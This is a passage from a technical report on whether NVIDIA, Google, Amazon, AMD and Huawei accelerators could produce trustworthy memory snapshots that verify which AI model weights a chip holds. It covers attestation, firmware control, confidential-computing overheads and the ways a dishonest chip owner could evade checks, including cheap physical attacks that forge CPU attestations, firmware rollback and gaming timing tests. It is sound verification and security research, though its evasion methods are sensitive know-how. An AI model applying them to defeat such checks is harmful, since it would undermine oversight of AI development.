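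The customer's programs run on the host in a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the operator. This requires a CPU with Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the two exchange encrypted data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. The driver and the GSP first agree on a master secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different kinds of traffic. The copy engines use 32 of these, with separate keys for each direction of transfer and separate keys for ordinary programs and the operating system.

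Gu and colleagues tested how much the firewall hides by writing a program that imitates a dishonest administrator. It read the entire 16-megabyte address range that contains an H100's registers, four bytes at a time.

| Result of the read | Confidential computing off | Confidential computing on |
|---|---|---|
| A value other than zero | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | about 11.8% | 99.78% |
| An error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

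The number of fields that returned a value fell from about 333,000 to 1,042. A zero may mean that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address, so an attacker learns little from it. NVIDIA leaves some registers readable because operators need them to manage the GPU, but it has not published what the 1,042 fields do. Gu and colleagues have asked NVIDIA to explain them.

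Nertney and Mandakolathur write that confidential mode also disables JTAG, a standard connection for debugging chips, and limits the server's remote-management processor to basic information about the card's health. It turns off the performance counters because an attacker could use them to guess what a program was doing. O'Gara and colleagues had suggested using such counters to identify workloads, but a verifier could read them on an H100 in confidential mode only if NVIDIA changed the design.

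The machine's operator chooses whether confidential mode is on. The card stores this setting in a memory chip and applies it at the next reset. A developer mode keeps the encryption but turns the performance counters back on. A GPU in that mode fails attestation, according to NVIDIA's release notes (2025).

### One attestation from request to verdict

The party that checks an H100 is usually a program inside the customer's confidential virtual machine. Gu and colleagues traced the procedure:

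1. The verifier asks for the five certificates. The GPU supplies the Attestation Certificate and the Device Identity Certificate, and the driver supplies the other three.
2. The verifier replaces the Root Certificate with its own copy, in case someone has tampered with the driver.
3. It checks the signatures up the chain, starting with the Device Identity Certificate. It also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
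4. If the chain passes, the verifier requests the attestation report. The GPU returns 64 measurement records, along with information that identifies its driver and firmware versions, all signed with the Attestation Key.
5. The verifier checks that signature using the public key in the Attestation Certificate.
6. It downloads two files of approved values from another NVIDIA server, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the start-up firmware stored on the card. The files have their own signatures and certificates, which it also checks.
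7. It compares the measurements in the report with the approved values. If any of them differs, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.
8. If everything matches, the customer can mark the GPU as ready, and the driver will start accepting work.

NVIDIA also runs a remote service that does these checks for the customer. Either way, the result depends on NVIDIA, which issues the identities, decides which to revoke and publishes the approved values. That suits a company renting GPUs, but not a state that suspects NVIDIA of helping the other side.

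### What the 64 records cover

Each record contains a hash of one component or group of settings, together with its size and a code for the type of measurement. The records cover:

- firmware, including the VBIOS and the firmware that comes with the driver;
- selected registers that show whether the GPU has set up confidential mode correctly;
- security events, errors and policies that affect how well the GPU protects its data.

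NVIDIA states that when eight GPUs work together on a server, attestation measures the configuration of both the GPUs and the switches between them.

The records don't cover the contents of the GPU's working memory, so two H100s with different models in memory could return identical measurements. NVIDIA considered measuring all of a GPU's registers and memory but decided this was impractical because there was too much data and the company would have had to produce approved values for all of it.

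Memory reporting avoids the second problem. The verifier doesn't need to know in advance what the memory should contain, because the prover has to explain the contents later. The amount of data is also less of an obstacle than it seems, because an H100 can read its own memory quickly.

The hardware that stores the measurements has a property that would be useful for recording snapshots. Firmware can extend a stored measurement but can't overwrite it. In the usual form of this technique, the chip combines the old value with the new item and hashes the result:

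new value = H(old value, new item)

Removing or changing an earlier item would change the final value. If a slot could hold a chain of snapshot hashes in this way, the prover could not drop one without detection. But the slot would have to keep its value through resets, or a counter elsewhere would have to show that a reset had erased it.

Attestation also differs from a memory report in its timing. It typically happens once, when a workload starts, according to NVIDIA's 2026 post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. NVIDIA recommends that customers repeat it regularly, but repeating it still wouldn't show which model was in memory.

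### From the A100 to Vera Rubin

NVIDIA has changed these features with each generation, so a verifier's options depend on which GPUs the prover owns.

NVIDIA's Ampere-generation A100 has no generally available confidential mode. NVIDIA built an experimental version that could keep data secret but could not protect programs or stop an attacker from altering data or programs. Microsoft offered it to selected customers in a preview. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a study from ETH Zurich, lists the A100 among the GPUs that don't support confidential computing.

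The H100 and H200, from the Hopper generation that introduced the full design, support it in two arrangements. In the first, each confidential virtual machine gets one GPU. In the second, called Protected PCIe, one virtual machine gets all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. The GPUs then encrypt their traffic with the host but not their traffic with each other over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. NVIDIA limits Protected PCIe to certain air-cooled servers.

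Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300, have dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink traffic. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential virtual machines with up to eight Blackwell GPUs and encrypted NVLink, but NVIDIA's release notes from the same month still allowed only one B200 per virtual machine. A user later reported on NVIDIA's developer forum that eight B200s were working with full encryption under driver version 590 (*How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*).

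Blackwell should also eventually work without the bounce buffer. The GPU would join the virtual machine's trusted area and read the virtual machine's private memory directly, while hardware encrypted the PCIe connection. The CPU, driver and operating system must also support this method. Gu and colleagues found that Hopper and Blackwell both still used bounce buffers with driver version 590, and that Linux gained initial support for the new method only in February 2026.

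NVIDIA says that Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, extends confidential computing across a whole NVL72 rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every connection between these chips, including NVLink. A company representative called the rack the "first rack-scale Trusted Execution Environment" in a briefing covered by CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. These are NVIDIA's own claims, not results from outside tests. If they are correct, the trust placed in a single confidential virtual machine could cover a model spread over far more than eight GPUs.

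### Does Blackwell encrypt its HBM?

According to published accounts, the H100 does not encrypt the data in its high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The accounts disagree about whether Blackwell does. NVIDIA treats HBM as safe from common attack tools because the memory sits inside the same package as the processor, where an attacker can't easily insert a device to read the connection.

Chrapek and colleagues write that the B100, an early Blackwell model, adds HBM encryption. They did not test it because no cloud company was offering it with confidential computing. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Khan, Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also states that data stays encrypted in GPU memory, but it measures speed and assumes the security guarantees hold.

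NVIDIA's own documents don't support the claim so far. The white paper presents encrypted NVLink as the new feature of multi-GPU confidential computing on Blackwell and makes no similar claim for HBM. It does mention keys for encrypting "GPU memories", but it covers Hopper and Blackwell together, so the phrase doesn't show whether Blackwell encrypts HBM. The release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with memory chips outside the processor's package, encrypts traffic between the processor and those chips. The entry for the B200, whose memory is inside the package, has no such statement.

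NVIDIA most likely encrypts memory where the wires are exposed and relies on the chip package to protect it elsewhere. Until NVIDIA confirms otherwise, a verifier should assume that the B200's HBM is unencrypted.

Encryption would be less useful for memory reports than for keeping a hospital's data private. The reporting firmware would still read the memory normally, because the chip would decrypt data as it arrived from the HBM. Encryption would mainly protect against a prover who tried to replace the HBM with a device that returned false contents, since the device would not have the key and its data would decrypt to nonsense. To detect subtler changes, or old data sent again, the chip would also need to check the memory's integrity.

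| Generation | Attestation | HBM encryption | Encryption between GPUs | Confidential computing on several GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Not in a released confidential mode | No | No | No |
| H100, H200 | Yes | No | No, in the eight-GPU mode | Eight GPUs in one server |
| B200, B300 | Yes | Claimed in research papers, unconfirmed by NVIDIA | Yes | Up to eight GPUs |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Yes | Unconfirmed | Yes, according to NVIDIA | 72 GPUs in one rack |

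### What confidential computing costs in speed

If memory reports relied on confidential mode, the prover would have to leave it on all the time, so its effect on speed would matter. Khan, Asad and Grunseid measured this effect on one server with eight B200s by running each job with the mode on and off and keeping everything else the same. All three work for Confidential.ai, which has a commercial interest in confidential computing.

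| Job | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, with tuned software | under 1% |
| Inference on four GPUs, with tuned software | about 1.5% |
| Inference on eight GPUs, with tuned software | about 3% |
| Inference with unmodified software | 30–40% in the worst cases |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Confidential computing did not slow the arithmetic. Most of the slowdown in inference on a single GPU came from sending the GPU its instructions. A program sends these as a long series of small tasks, over a channel that confidential computing encrypts. In a test on one GPU, submitting a task took 15.7 microseconds with confidential computing on and 3.45 microseconds with it off.

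A typical step of inference involves many such tasks, so tuning how the software submits them makes a large difference. Khan, Asad and Grunseid imitated a step with about 181 tasks. In confidential mode, it took 2.4 times as long as normal when the program submitted the tasks one at a time, but only 4% longer when the program recorded the whole sequence in advance and submitted it in one go.

When several GPUs share a job, encrypting the data they send each other over NVLink becomes the main source of overhead. In inference, this overhead is largest for jobs with long prompts and short answers. In training, the GPUs exchange large amounts of data after every update, and Khan, Asad and Grunseid attribute the entire 10–13% overhead to encrypting that traffic. Software can't remove this overhead as easily. But a memory report doesn't need to hide the data the prover's chips send each other,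 so NVIDIA could in principle offer a mode with attestation and protected memory but without encrypted NVLink, much as it does on Hopper.

Other measurements of inference give broadly similar results. NVIDIA's 2026 post advertises up to 98% of normal performance on the B300. Its table shows throughput losses of 1.0% to 7.5% across 14 settings, averaging 3.9%, and only two settings lost 2% or less. Chrapek and colleagues ran a small language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, on a single rented H100. They found losses of about 4% to 8%, which shrank as the GPU was given more work at a time.

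These tests didn't include taking snapshots, which would have a different bottleneck. Copying data between the GPU and the host in confidential mode reached only about 10 gigabytes a second on the B200, because the driver currently does the encryption for each GPU on a single CPU core. At that speed, an 80-gigabyte snapshot would take 8 seconds to copy, compared with 1.25 seconds in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster. If every copy stopped the whole training run, 10,000 snapshots a day would leave it idle for 80,000 of the 86,400 seconds in a day. So the copying would have to happen in the background unless NVIDIA found a faster way to encrypt the data.

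### Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei

The other large AI chip makers describe some similar features, but outside researchers know NVIDIA's design best. In 2025, Chrapek and colleagues described NVIDIA's TEE as the only accelerator TEE coming into large-scale use.

Google uses its TPUs in Private AI Compute, a service it announced in November 2025 for requests too demanding for a phone to handle. According to Google, the phone uses remote attestation to check that it is connecting to a protected environment before it sends any data. This is meant to assure users that Google's own staff can't read their requests.

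Amazon's Trainium servers use its Nitro System, in which separate cards handle storage, networking and management. Amazon says its staff cannot log in to a customer's machine or read its memory. In 2024 it said that Trainium2 would support encrypted communication between devices. Nitro mainly protects the machine around the accelerator, but a memory report would need similar protection inside the accelerator.

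Google and Amazon would also be unusual provers, because they design their chips and run most of them in their own data centers. Either company could sign the firmware, certify the chips' identities and own the cluster under inspection, so it could cheat without an outside chipmaker's help. A verifier would therefore have more reason to insist on an independent register of their chips and outside signatures for firmware updates.

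AMD's SEV technology can protect the virtual machine that controls an NVIDIA H100. For its own Instinct MI350 accelerators, AMD advertises trusted firmware, hardware integrity checks and encrypted communication between GPUs. These features are useful, but a verifier can't tell from an advertised feature which components the chip measures or who can read its keys.

In 2024, Huawei researchers described Ascend-CC, a system that protects models and data on the company's Ascend accelerators. Unlike NVIDIA's design, it doesn't need a protected virtual machine on the host. It also attests to the task the accelerator is running. Both properties would suit memory reporting, where the prover controls the host and the verifier cares about the work itself. But Ascend-CC was a research prototype, so a verifier couldn't assume that the Ascend chips in a Chinese data center have the same protection.

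## Where do current chips fall short?

NVIDIA's recent accelerators can prove which chip is responding and which firmware it started with, but they have no documented way to take a snapshot of their memory or keep a record of one. The table scores three generations against the eight requirements. "Missing" means there is no published sign of the feature. NVIDIA's closed firmware might contain it, but a verifier couldn't rely on that.

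| Requirement | A100 | H100 | Blackwell | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Unknown | Met | Met | H100 and Blackwell GPUs have a secret key fused in at the factory. Published accounts don't show whether each A100 has its own key. |
| Firmware control | Partly met | Met | Met | All three have secure boot and rollback protection. Some A100 boards can't revoke keys. |
| Attestation | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | Some A100 boards can attest to their firmware. The newer GPUs also attest to their settings, but as part of a mode the owner can turn off. |
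| Memory access | Unknown | Partly met | Unknown | Firmware on the H100 can read protected memory when the host's driver asks it to. |
| Unpredictable timing | Missing | Missing | Missing | No documented feature starts a snapshot, at random or otherwise. |
| Protected record | Missing | Missing | Missing | No documented feature stores hashes of the working memory. |
| Completeness | Missing | Missing | Missing | Nothing numbers the reports or reveals a server that the owner has left out. |
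| Physical protection | Partly met | Partly met | Partly met | The memory is inside the chip package, which is hard to open. NVIDIA doesn't claim protection against sophisticated physical attacks. |

The newer GPUs best meet the requirements that memory reporting shares with confidential computing. Cloud customers need to know that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware, but they have no use for random snapshots of their own data, so NVIDIA had no commercial reason to build a snapshot feature.

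### Identity and firmware control

NVIDIA has sold the A100 both with and without a second security chip, called the CEC. It told customers that it began offering boards without the CEC because of a severe supply shortage. According to Lenovo Press, these boards still have secure boot and rollback protection but can't attest to their firmware or revoke keys, so a verifier would have to find out which kind of board each A100 is on.

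The evidence for rollback protection is stronger for the H100. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* states that a Hopper server with firmware version 1.8.0 or later does not support a return to version 1.7.1 or earlier. This suggests that the hardware blocks the older versions, as a verifier would need it to, but "not supported" could also just mean that NVIDIA won't help an owner who tries to install them.

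The scores for firmware control assume that the verifier trusts NVIDIA, which signs the firmware.

### Attestation doesn't track the weights

The H100's attestation covers its firmware and settings but not the model weights in its memory, so a company could replace an approved model with one it is secretly training and every later attestation report would look the same. If the approved firmware took snapshots of memory, attestation would be good evidence that they were genuine, but existing firmware has no documented snapshot feature.

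### The H100 can already read its own protected memory

The nearest thing to a snapshot feature is a service that the H100's management processor, the GSP, provides to the driver. In confidential mode, the driver can't read the GPU's protected memory directly, so it sends the GSP a request specifying which data to copy and how much. The GSP encrypts the data and copies it to shared memory on the host, where the driver reads and decrypts it.

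Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the host and the GSP during the life of one virtual machine, of which 453 were reads. This shows that a processor running only NVIDIA's firmware can read protected memory through an existing hardware path, which new firmware couldn't create if it were missing.

But the driver determines what the GSP reads and when, and in memory reporting the prover controls the driver. Published accounts also don't establish whether the GSP can read every address, or whether a workload could interfere with its reads. Gu and colleagues timed transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes. Reading 80 gigabytes in 4,096-byte transfers would take about 20 million requests, so a snapshot would need a faster method.

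It would also have to cover the small part of memory outside the protected region. Otherwise the prover could hide weights there.

A prover could also destroy evidence by triggering the reset that wipes memory between customers. NVIDIA's white paper mentions no permanent counter that would record these resets.

### Why an honest owner might leave confidential mode off

A cloud customer can refuse to send data to a GPU that isn't in confidential mode. A company that trains on its own chips has no outside operator to hide its data from, so it may never turn the mode on. A verifier therefore can't treat a missing attestation from an H100 as a sign of cheating unless a law or treaty requires owners to use the mode.

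Such a rule would hinder large training runs on H100s, because these runs need many servers to exchange data quickly. Chrapek and colleagues report that confidential H100 machines in the cloud had to send this data through the CPU, which limited it to 3 gigabytes a second, compared with 40 without confidential computing. A run that depends on fast connections between servers could become impractical at the lower speed.

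Owners whose servers have CPUs without a TEE would also have to replace those CPUs.

### Closed firmware and software

A verifier can confirm that a GPU is running NVIDIA's approved firmware but can't check what that firmware does, because NVIDIA keeps most of the code closed-source. Parts of CUDA, the NVIDIA software that programs use to run work on a GPU, are closed-source too. Gu and colleagues had to guess how CUDA protects weights and training data on the way to the chip.

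NVIDIA could let approved experts read the code privately, as long as they could also compile it and compare the result with the firmware on the chips.

### Built for the customer, not the verifier

Nertney and Mandakolathur describe confidential computing as protecting software from the machine's "owner/operators". The design treats the customer as honest and the operator as a possible attacker. An AI company that trains on its own chips is both customer and operator, and the design includes no role for a verifier.

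Gu and colleagues note that recent attacks on NVIDIA GPUs typically assume that the attacker can already use the GPU directly. A dishonest cloud operator would first have to break into the customer's virtual machine to get that access, but a prover runs the virtual machine itself and so has direct access from the start. Firmware that makes memory reports would therefore have to withstand hostile programs running on the same chip, which is harder than keeping out the host.

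NVIDIA also excludes denial of service from its threat model (the list of attacks a design should withstand). Nertney and Mandakolathur give the examples of an operator cutting off a customer's network or disconnecting a GPU's power. A customer would notice this and could move to another cloud company. But a prover benefits when a chip that holds evidence of cheating stops reporting, so a verifier has to treat lost reports as possible cheating.

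Features that stop outsiders from reading the memory can also stop the verifier. Suppose an inspector at a data center wants to read an H100's memory. With confidential mode off, an administrator can read it from the host, but the prover controls the host and could show the inspector false data. With the mode on, the GPU blocks that route and disables the debugging connection and the performance counters, which the inspector might have used instead.

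A similar problem arises when an AI company rents chips from a cloud company. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises that confidential computing keeps models, training data and prompts isolated throughout the AI lifecycle. The better this isolation works, the less the cloud company can tell a regulator about what its customer is running, though it could still report how many chips the customer rented, for how long, and how much power they drew.

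Memory reporting could still work with confidential computing. The firmware could hash the protected memory without revealing its contents, and the protection would help stop the host from swapping the weights during the snapshot. But NVIDIA would have to add a function that runs on the verifier's behalf and that the customer can't refuse.

### Weaknesses in the traffic between host and GPU

Gu and colleagues also tested how well the H100 protects the data it exchanges with the host. They identified six paths for this data and examined each from the position of a dishonest administrator.

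| Path | What the administrator could do |
|---|---|
| Commands to the GSP | See information about the commands, and possibly reorder, repeat or skip some |
| Memory transfers through the GSP | Estimate the size of a transfer from how long it takes |
| Reports of memory errors | See when the GPU records an error |
| Automatic movement of data between CPU and GPU memory | See some of the queue information, and perhaps try to redirect commands |
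| Memory wiping | See the wiping commands, and tamper with the signal that a wipe has finished |
| CUDA programs | Unknown, because the software is closed |

Most of these weaknesses arise because NVIDIA encrypts or signs the main contents of the messages but leaves some of the surrounding information unprotected in memory shared with the host. The H100's secure processor, SEC2, can decrypt data but can't encrypt it, so its signals to the driver are unprotected.

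Gu and colleagues don't report reading a customer's data or model. They rate the risk from the error reports as low, and expect signatures to stop the GPU from running altered commands. They told NVIDIA about all their findings and recommended encrypting the exposed information. They tested an H100 with driver versions 550 and 570, so newer drivers may behave differently.

The leaks hardly matter for memory reporting, because the prover already knows what its own chips are doing. The ability to skip commands matters more, and is another reason for the chip to start snapshots by itself. If the host had to send the snapshot command, a prover could withhold it without using the weakness Gu and colleagues found, because the prover controls the driver.

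### The CPU as a weak point

A GPU in confidential mode depends on the host CPU to protect the virtual machine that uses the GPU. NVIDIA says its remote service checks the GPU's report together with measurements from the CPU. If an attacker can forge the CPU measurements, a genuine GPU report no longer shows that the work is protected.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues report that they used physical access and under $1,000 of equipment to forge attestations, including some that made unprotected GPU work appear protected.

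Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) says the result does not change the company's earlier position that such physical attacks are out of scope. It lists the fourth and fifth generations of Intel's Xeon server processors and the Xeon 6 as affected. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations because it also considers such attacks out of scope. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* notes that both companies responded the same way to two earlier physical attacks.

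NVIDIA's stated goals go further. Its white paper, published two months before the replies, lists protection against devices that eavesdrop on the CPU's memory as an aim of confidential computing. But Intel and AMD design the encryption for that memory, so NVIDIA can't achieve that alone.

The CPU makers' position is reasonable for their usual customers. A large cloud company guards its buildings and would lose business if its staff attacked customers' machines. But in memory reporting, the prover owns the building, so a verifier should expect the attacks that Intel and AMD exclude. The low cost of these attacks also weakens Ansari's assumption that companies avoiding regulation would mostly attack a chip's logic. Almost any company could afford $1,000 of equipment, although it would still need skilled staff willing to break the law.

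A verifier therefore shouldn't rely on a CPU's attestation when the prover has unsupervised access to the machine. Inspectors could watch the servers, but the attestation would then depend on the inspectors. The GPU could instead make and sign a report without using the CPU's protection. Chuang and colleagues don't describe extracting a key from a GPU, so their attack would not by itself defeat such a report.

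### Fixes and newer findings

Intel has no fix for its current processors. Chuang and colleagues reported in 2026 that Intel says it can't update these processors' memory encryption through microcode, the low-level code that controls them. The researchers expect this kind of attack to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

Some services that rely on TEEs have instead started to check where the hardware is. Their users can require proof that a server is in a secure cloud facility, or accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure places. A regulator could use the same approach for chips held by a cloud company it trusts. It wouldn't help one state verify another's chips, because the prover would own the buildings.

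A list of approved processors could also help a verifier catch a prover that extracted one CPU's key and used it to forge attestations for many machines. If the verifier knew which processor belonged in each server, it could notice the duplicates.

Chipmakers sometimes address problems they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another problem that requires physical access and also falls outside the company's threat model. AMD began releasing mitigations for it in December 2025. A verifier could ask for more such mitigations but would have no guarantee of getting them.

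Researchers also keep finding flaws that this exclusion doesn't cover. Tom's Hardware reported in 2026 that a malicious cloud host could forge attestation reports from AMD processors. Gu and colleagues cite twelve publications since 2022 on security flaws in AMD's and Intel's protected virtual machines. Some flaws can be fixed with updates, so a verifier would need to know which version every CPU and GPU was running.

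### Physical attacks on the GPU itself

NVIDIA's threat model includes basic physical attacks, such as recording the data that passes between the CPU and the GPU. It excludes sophisticated ones, such as opening the package to probe the HBM or the connections inside. Gu and colleagues consider these sophisticated attacks difficult and likely to damage the chip permanently.

That risk would discourage a thief with one chip more than a prover with thousands to practise on.

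It is unclear whether Blackwell encrypts its HBM. Tinfoil (2026), a confidential computing vendor, says it doesn't, contradicting Chrapek and colleagues. Tinfoil's account is more recent and fits NVIDIA's own documents better, but neither source reports testing the memory.

### What the features achieve against remote and low-budget cheating

Many provers would never attack the hardware, because they lack the skill or fear prosecution. The H100's unique key, signed firmware and protected memory already make it hard for these provers to imitate the chip, load altered firmware or change the protected memory from the host. They also can't resend an old encrypted message between the CPU and the GPU, because both sides count the messages and the GPU would reject the copy.

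A verifier could already use the unique keys to check a company's list of H100s. If it sent a fresh challenge to every chip on the list, the signed answers would show that the company had access to that many genuine chips. This could help with a chip register, though it would not reveal chips left off the list.

The features would work best for a regulator checking an AI company that rents its chips. The AI company could run its own programs but couldn't open the servers or connect equipment to them, so physical attacks would require help from the cloud company's staff. A regulator that trusted the cloud company to prevent this could accept the CPU's attestation as well as the GPU's. It would then know that the chips were genuine and running approved firmware, but would still need a way to find out which weights they held.

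## Can firmware or software make existing chips report reliably?

NVIDIA could probably add snapshots to its recent GPUs with a firmware update, but nobody else could, and the update wouldn't make the chips harder to attack physically. For accelerators that can't attest to their own firmware, Shavit suggests relying on the host CPU. Other checks need no secret key in the chip and depend instead on how fast the chip can calculate or how much data its memory can hold.

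### Delivering new firmware with the driver

The H100's management processor, the GSP, gets its firmware from the driver when the GPU starts up. Gu and colleagues note that this makes the firmware easy to update. NVIDIA could therefore include snapshot firmware in an ordinary driver release, and the owner would only have to install it and restart the machine.

The new firmware could use features the H100 already has. The GSP can read protected memory, and the chip can sign reports with a key that the host can't read. The GPU also agrees on new encryption keys with the driver at start-up, so it presumably has a source of random numbers, which the firmware could use to choose when to take snapshots.

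The GSP is a small control processor and would take too long to hash 80 gigabytes itself, so its firmware would have to use the GPU's arithmetic units. Published accounts don't show whether the GSP can use them without help from the driver, which the prover controls.

A permanent counter would be harder to add. The H100's card has a small, separate memory chip that stores the confidential mode setting, but the owner could rewrite or replace such a chip. If the data center has an outside connection, a server that the verifier trusts could keep the count instead. At each start, the GPU would request the number of its last record from the server, and the firmware would not run any work until it received a signed answer. An isolated data center would need such a server on site, in a room that the prover couldn't enter alone.

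### Versions that NVIDIA has already signed

The driver supplies the firmware, so an owner could remove the snapshot feature by restarting its GPUs with last year's driver, whose firmware still has a valid NVIDIA signature.

NVIDIA could block this by raising the minimum firmware version the GPU accepts. The H100 seems able to block some older firmware, but it is unclear whether this protection covers the firmware files that come with the driver or only the firmware stored on the card. Raising the minimum would be risky for honest owners. Many stay on an old driver because they have tested their software with it, and they couldn't go back if the snapshot firmware crashed long training runs.

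Even if a GPU can't block old firmware, the verifier can detect it. The H100 derives its Attestation Key partly from measurements of its firmware, so different firmware can produce a different key. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that its attestation software returns, including whether the firmware identity in the GPU's certificate matches the one in its report. A verifier could therefore reject reports made by old versions. But the GPU would keep working, so rejecting its reports only helps if the rules treat a chip without valid reports as a violation.

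The number of snapshots would also reveal long periods on old firmware. At 0.1 snapshots per chip per day, 1,000 chips should produce about 3,000 snapshots in 30 days, with a standard deviation of about 55. If the prover ran old firmware half the time, the verifier would receive only about 1,500. The prover might claim that the chips had been switched off, but the verifier could check that claim against the data center's electricity use.

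### What only NVIDIA could do

The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so neither an owner nor a government could write the update without the company's help. NVIDIA would have to:

1. write and test the firmware for each generation, since the start-up process differs between them (from Blackwell on, for example, the GSP can also start through the secure processor, SEC2);
2. let the verifier's experts examine the code;
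3. sign the firmware and publish its approved measurements, so that the verifier can recognise it;
4. raise the minimum version on GPUs that support this, and publish fixes quickly if the update causes problems.

The US government could probably pressure NVIDIA to do this. China would have much less influence over the company and more reason to suspect the result. When NVIDIA first described Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centers, it wrote that its GPUs "do not have hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors". TRT World reports that China's cybersecurity regulator had asked the company whether location checks could act as backdoors. NVIDIA would find it much harder to defend firmware that reads all of a GPU's memory and that the owner can't remove.

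NVIDIA has restricted what owners can do with their GPUs before. In 2021 it began limiting how fast some of its gaming cards could mine cryptocurrency, so that miners would buy fewer of them. Within weeks of launching one of these cards, NVIDIA accidentally released a driver that removed its limit. By 2022 miners had software that removed the limit from most of the others.

The cards accepted the accidentally released driver as genuine, and NVIDIA couldn't recall the copies that people had downloaded. Similarly, one mistakenly signed firmware version could let provers bypass snapshots unless the GPUs could later block that version. A prover hiding a forbidden training run would also have more money and a stronger motive than most miners. Snapshots are easier to enforce than the mining limit in one respect, because the firmware can record everything for later interpretation, whereas the limiter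 had to detect mining while it was happening.

### Binding an accelerator to a host CPU

Some accelerators can't prove which firmware they run. Shavit suggests that such a chip might have to be "permanently mated" to a host CPU that can, and that the CPU would then do the logging. The CPU would interrupt the accelerator at random moments, read its memory, hash the contents and sign the result.

For these reports to be reliable, the binding would have to guarantee several things:

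- The accelerator must not work with any other host. Otherwise the prover could move it to an ordinary server for the forbidden run and return it before an inspection. An accelerator without its own key can't prove which machine it is in, so the binding would have to be physical, with solder, resin or a sealed case.
- The CPU must be able to stop the accelerator and read all of its memory. On an H100, this would mean keeping confidential mode off.
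- The accelerator must return its real memory contents. If the prover could load altered firmware on it, the CPU would faithfully sign false data.
- The accelerator must not exchange data with other machines in ways that the CPU can't control. In large clusters, GPUs send each other data over NVLink or through network cards without passing it through the CPU, so the prover could move weights away during a snapshot.
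- The CPU must resist its owner.

The last condition is the hardest to meet because Chuang and colleagues' cheap physical attack works on the server CPUs that would do this job. A prover who can open the case would probably find the CPU easier to attack than an H100, so binding makes sense mainly for accelerators with no security of their own.

Binding would also make snapshots slower. The CPU can't hash the data until it receives it, so the accelerator would have to stay frozen for the whole copy, which took 14% of the day in the earlier example of a 100,000-chip cluster. The accelerator could make a duplicate in its own memory and resume computing, but the prover's program might then alter the duplicate before the CPU received it. The CPU could run the hashing on the accelerator instead, but the result would then depend again on the accelerator computing and reporting the hash correctly.

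Repairs would also cause problems. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators, with eight in each server, has 12,500 servers. If 1% of the servers needed a new CPU or main board each year, 1,000 accelerators would lose the component they were bound to. Inspectors would have to watch technicians bind each accelerator to a new component, or the owner would have to scrap it.

In some newer products, the manufacturer has already done part of this. NVIDIA's GB200, for instance, has one CPU and two Blackwell GPUs on the same board. These GPUs can attest to their own firmware, though, so they have less need for a CPU to attest for them. The A100 would benefit more, but it usually sits in a server whose CPU the owner can replace within a few hours.

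### Timing a calculation

Software-based attestation doesn't use secret keys. The verifier sends the chip a random number, and the chip runs an agreed program that combines this number with the contents of its memory. The number also determines the order in which the program reads the memory, so the chip can't calculate the answer in advance. The chip must return the right answer before a deadline.

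The deadline exposes cheating. If the prover has changed the program or part of the memory, it has to keep a clean copy of the original and redirect every read of the changed part to that copy, which adds instructions to each step. If the agreed program is already as fast as the chip allows, the extra instructions make the answer late.

Suppose the unmodified program uses 40 instructions per step and takes 1.00 second on an H100, give or take half a percent. If a prover adds two instructions to each step, the program takes about 1.05 seconds. With a deadline of 1.02 seconds, the verifier would accept the unmodified program and reject the modified one.

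SAGE, which Ivanov and colleagues published in 2023, applies this idea to GPUs. According to Gu and colleagues, it uses SGX, a protected area in Intel CPUs, as a local verifier that establishes a "dynamic root of trust" on the GPU. That is, trust begins with a check on a running GPU rather than with fixed code at start-up. Since the GPU needs no secret key, the approach could in principle work on chips that have no way to attest.

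A nearby verifier is useful because the timing margins are small. In the example above, only 30 milliseconds separate the deadline from the cheat's answer, and a message needs about 10 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres through fibre and back. Ordinary variation in network delay could use up much of the rest. A ten-second program would widen the gap to 300 milliseconds, but would also stop the chip for ten times as long. Placing the verifier in the same server removes the network delay, but gives the prover physical access to the verifier, so the prover could attack the CPU, as it could with host binding.

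The argument also assumes that the verifier knows exactly how fast the chip can run. A prover who ran the altered H100 at a 6% higher clock speed would finish in 0.99 seconds and pass. The prover could also forward the question to a faster chip. The H200 reads its memory about 43% faster than the H100, so if memory speed limits the program, an H200 could do the altered calculation in about 0.73 seconds, wait a little, and answer on time. Somebody might also find a way to make the agreed program 5% faster, which would be enough to hide the extra instructions. This is hard to rule out on NVIDIA's GPUs because the company publishes little about the machine instructions they actually run.

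Without a key, the verifier can't tell which chip answered, so the prover could use one clean GPU to answer for many. The verifier can limit this by testing all the chips at once. If each calculation takes one second, 500 GPUs need at least two seconds to answer for 1,000.

A chip that passes the test was running a known program at that moment, and the program could then hash the rest of the memory. But the request reaches the chip through the prover's network, so the prover could see it arrive and move the forbidden weights to the host before the test begins. To take snapshots at random times, the known program would have to stay in control for weeks while the prover's programs ran on the same chip, and nothing in the hardware would stop those programs from removing it. Timing checks therefore suit an inspector's visit better than continuous monitoring.

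### Filling the memory with known data

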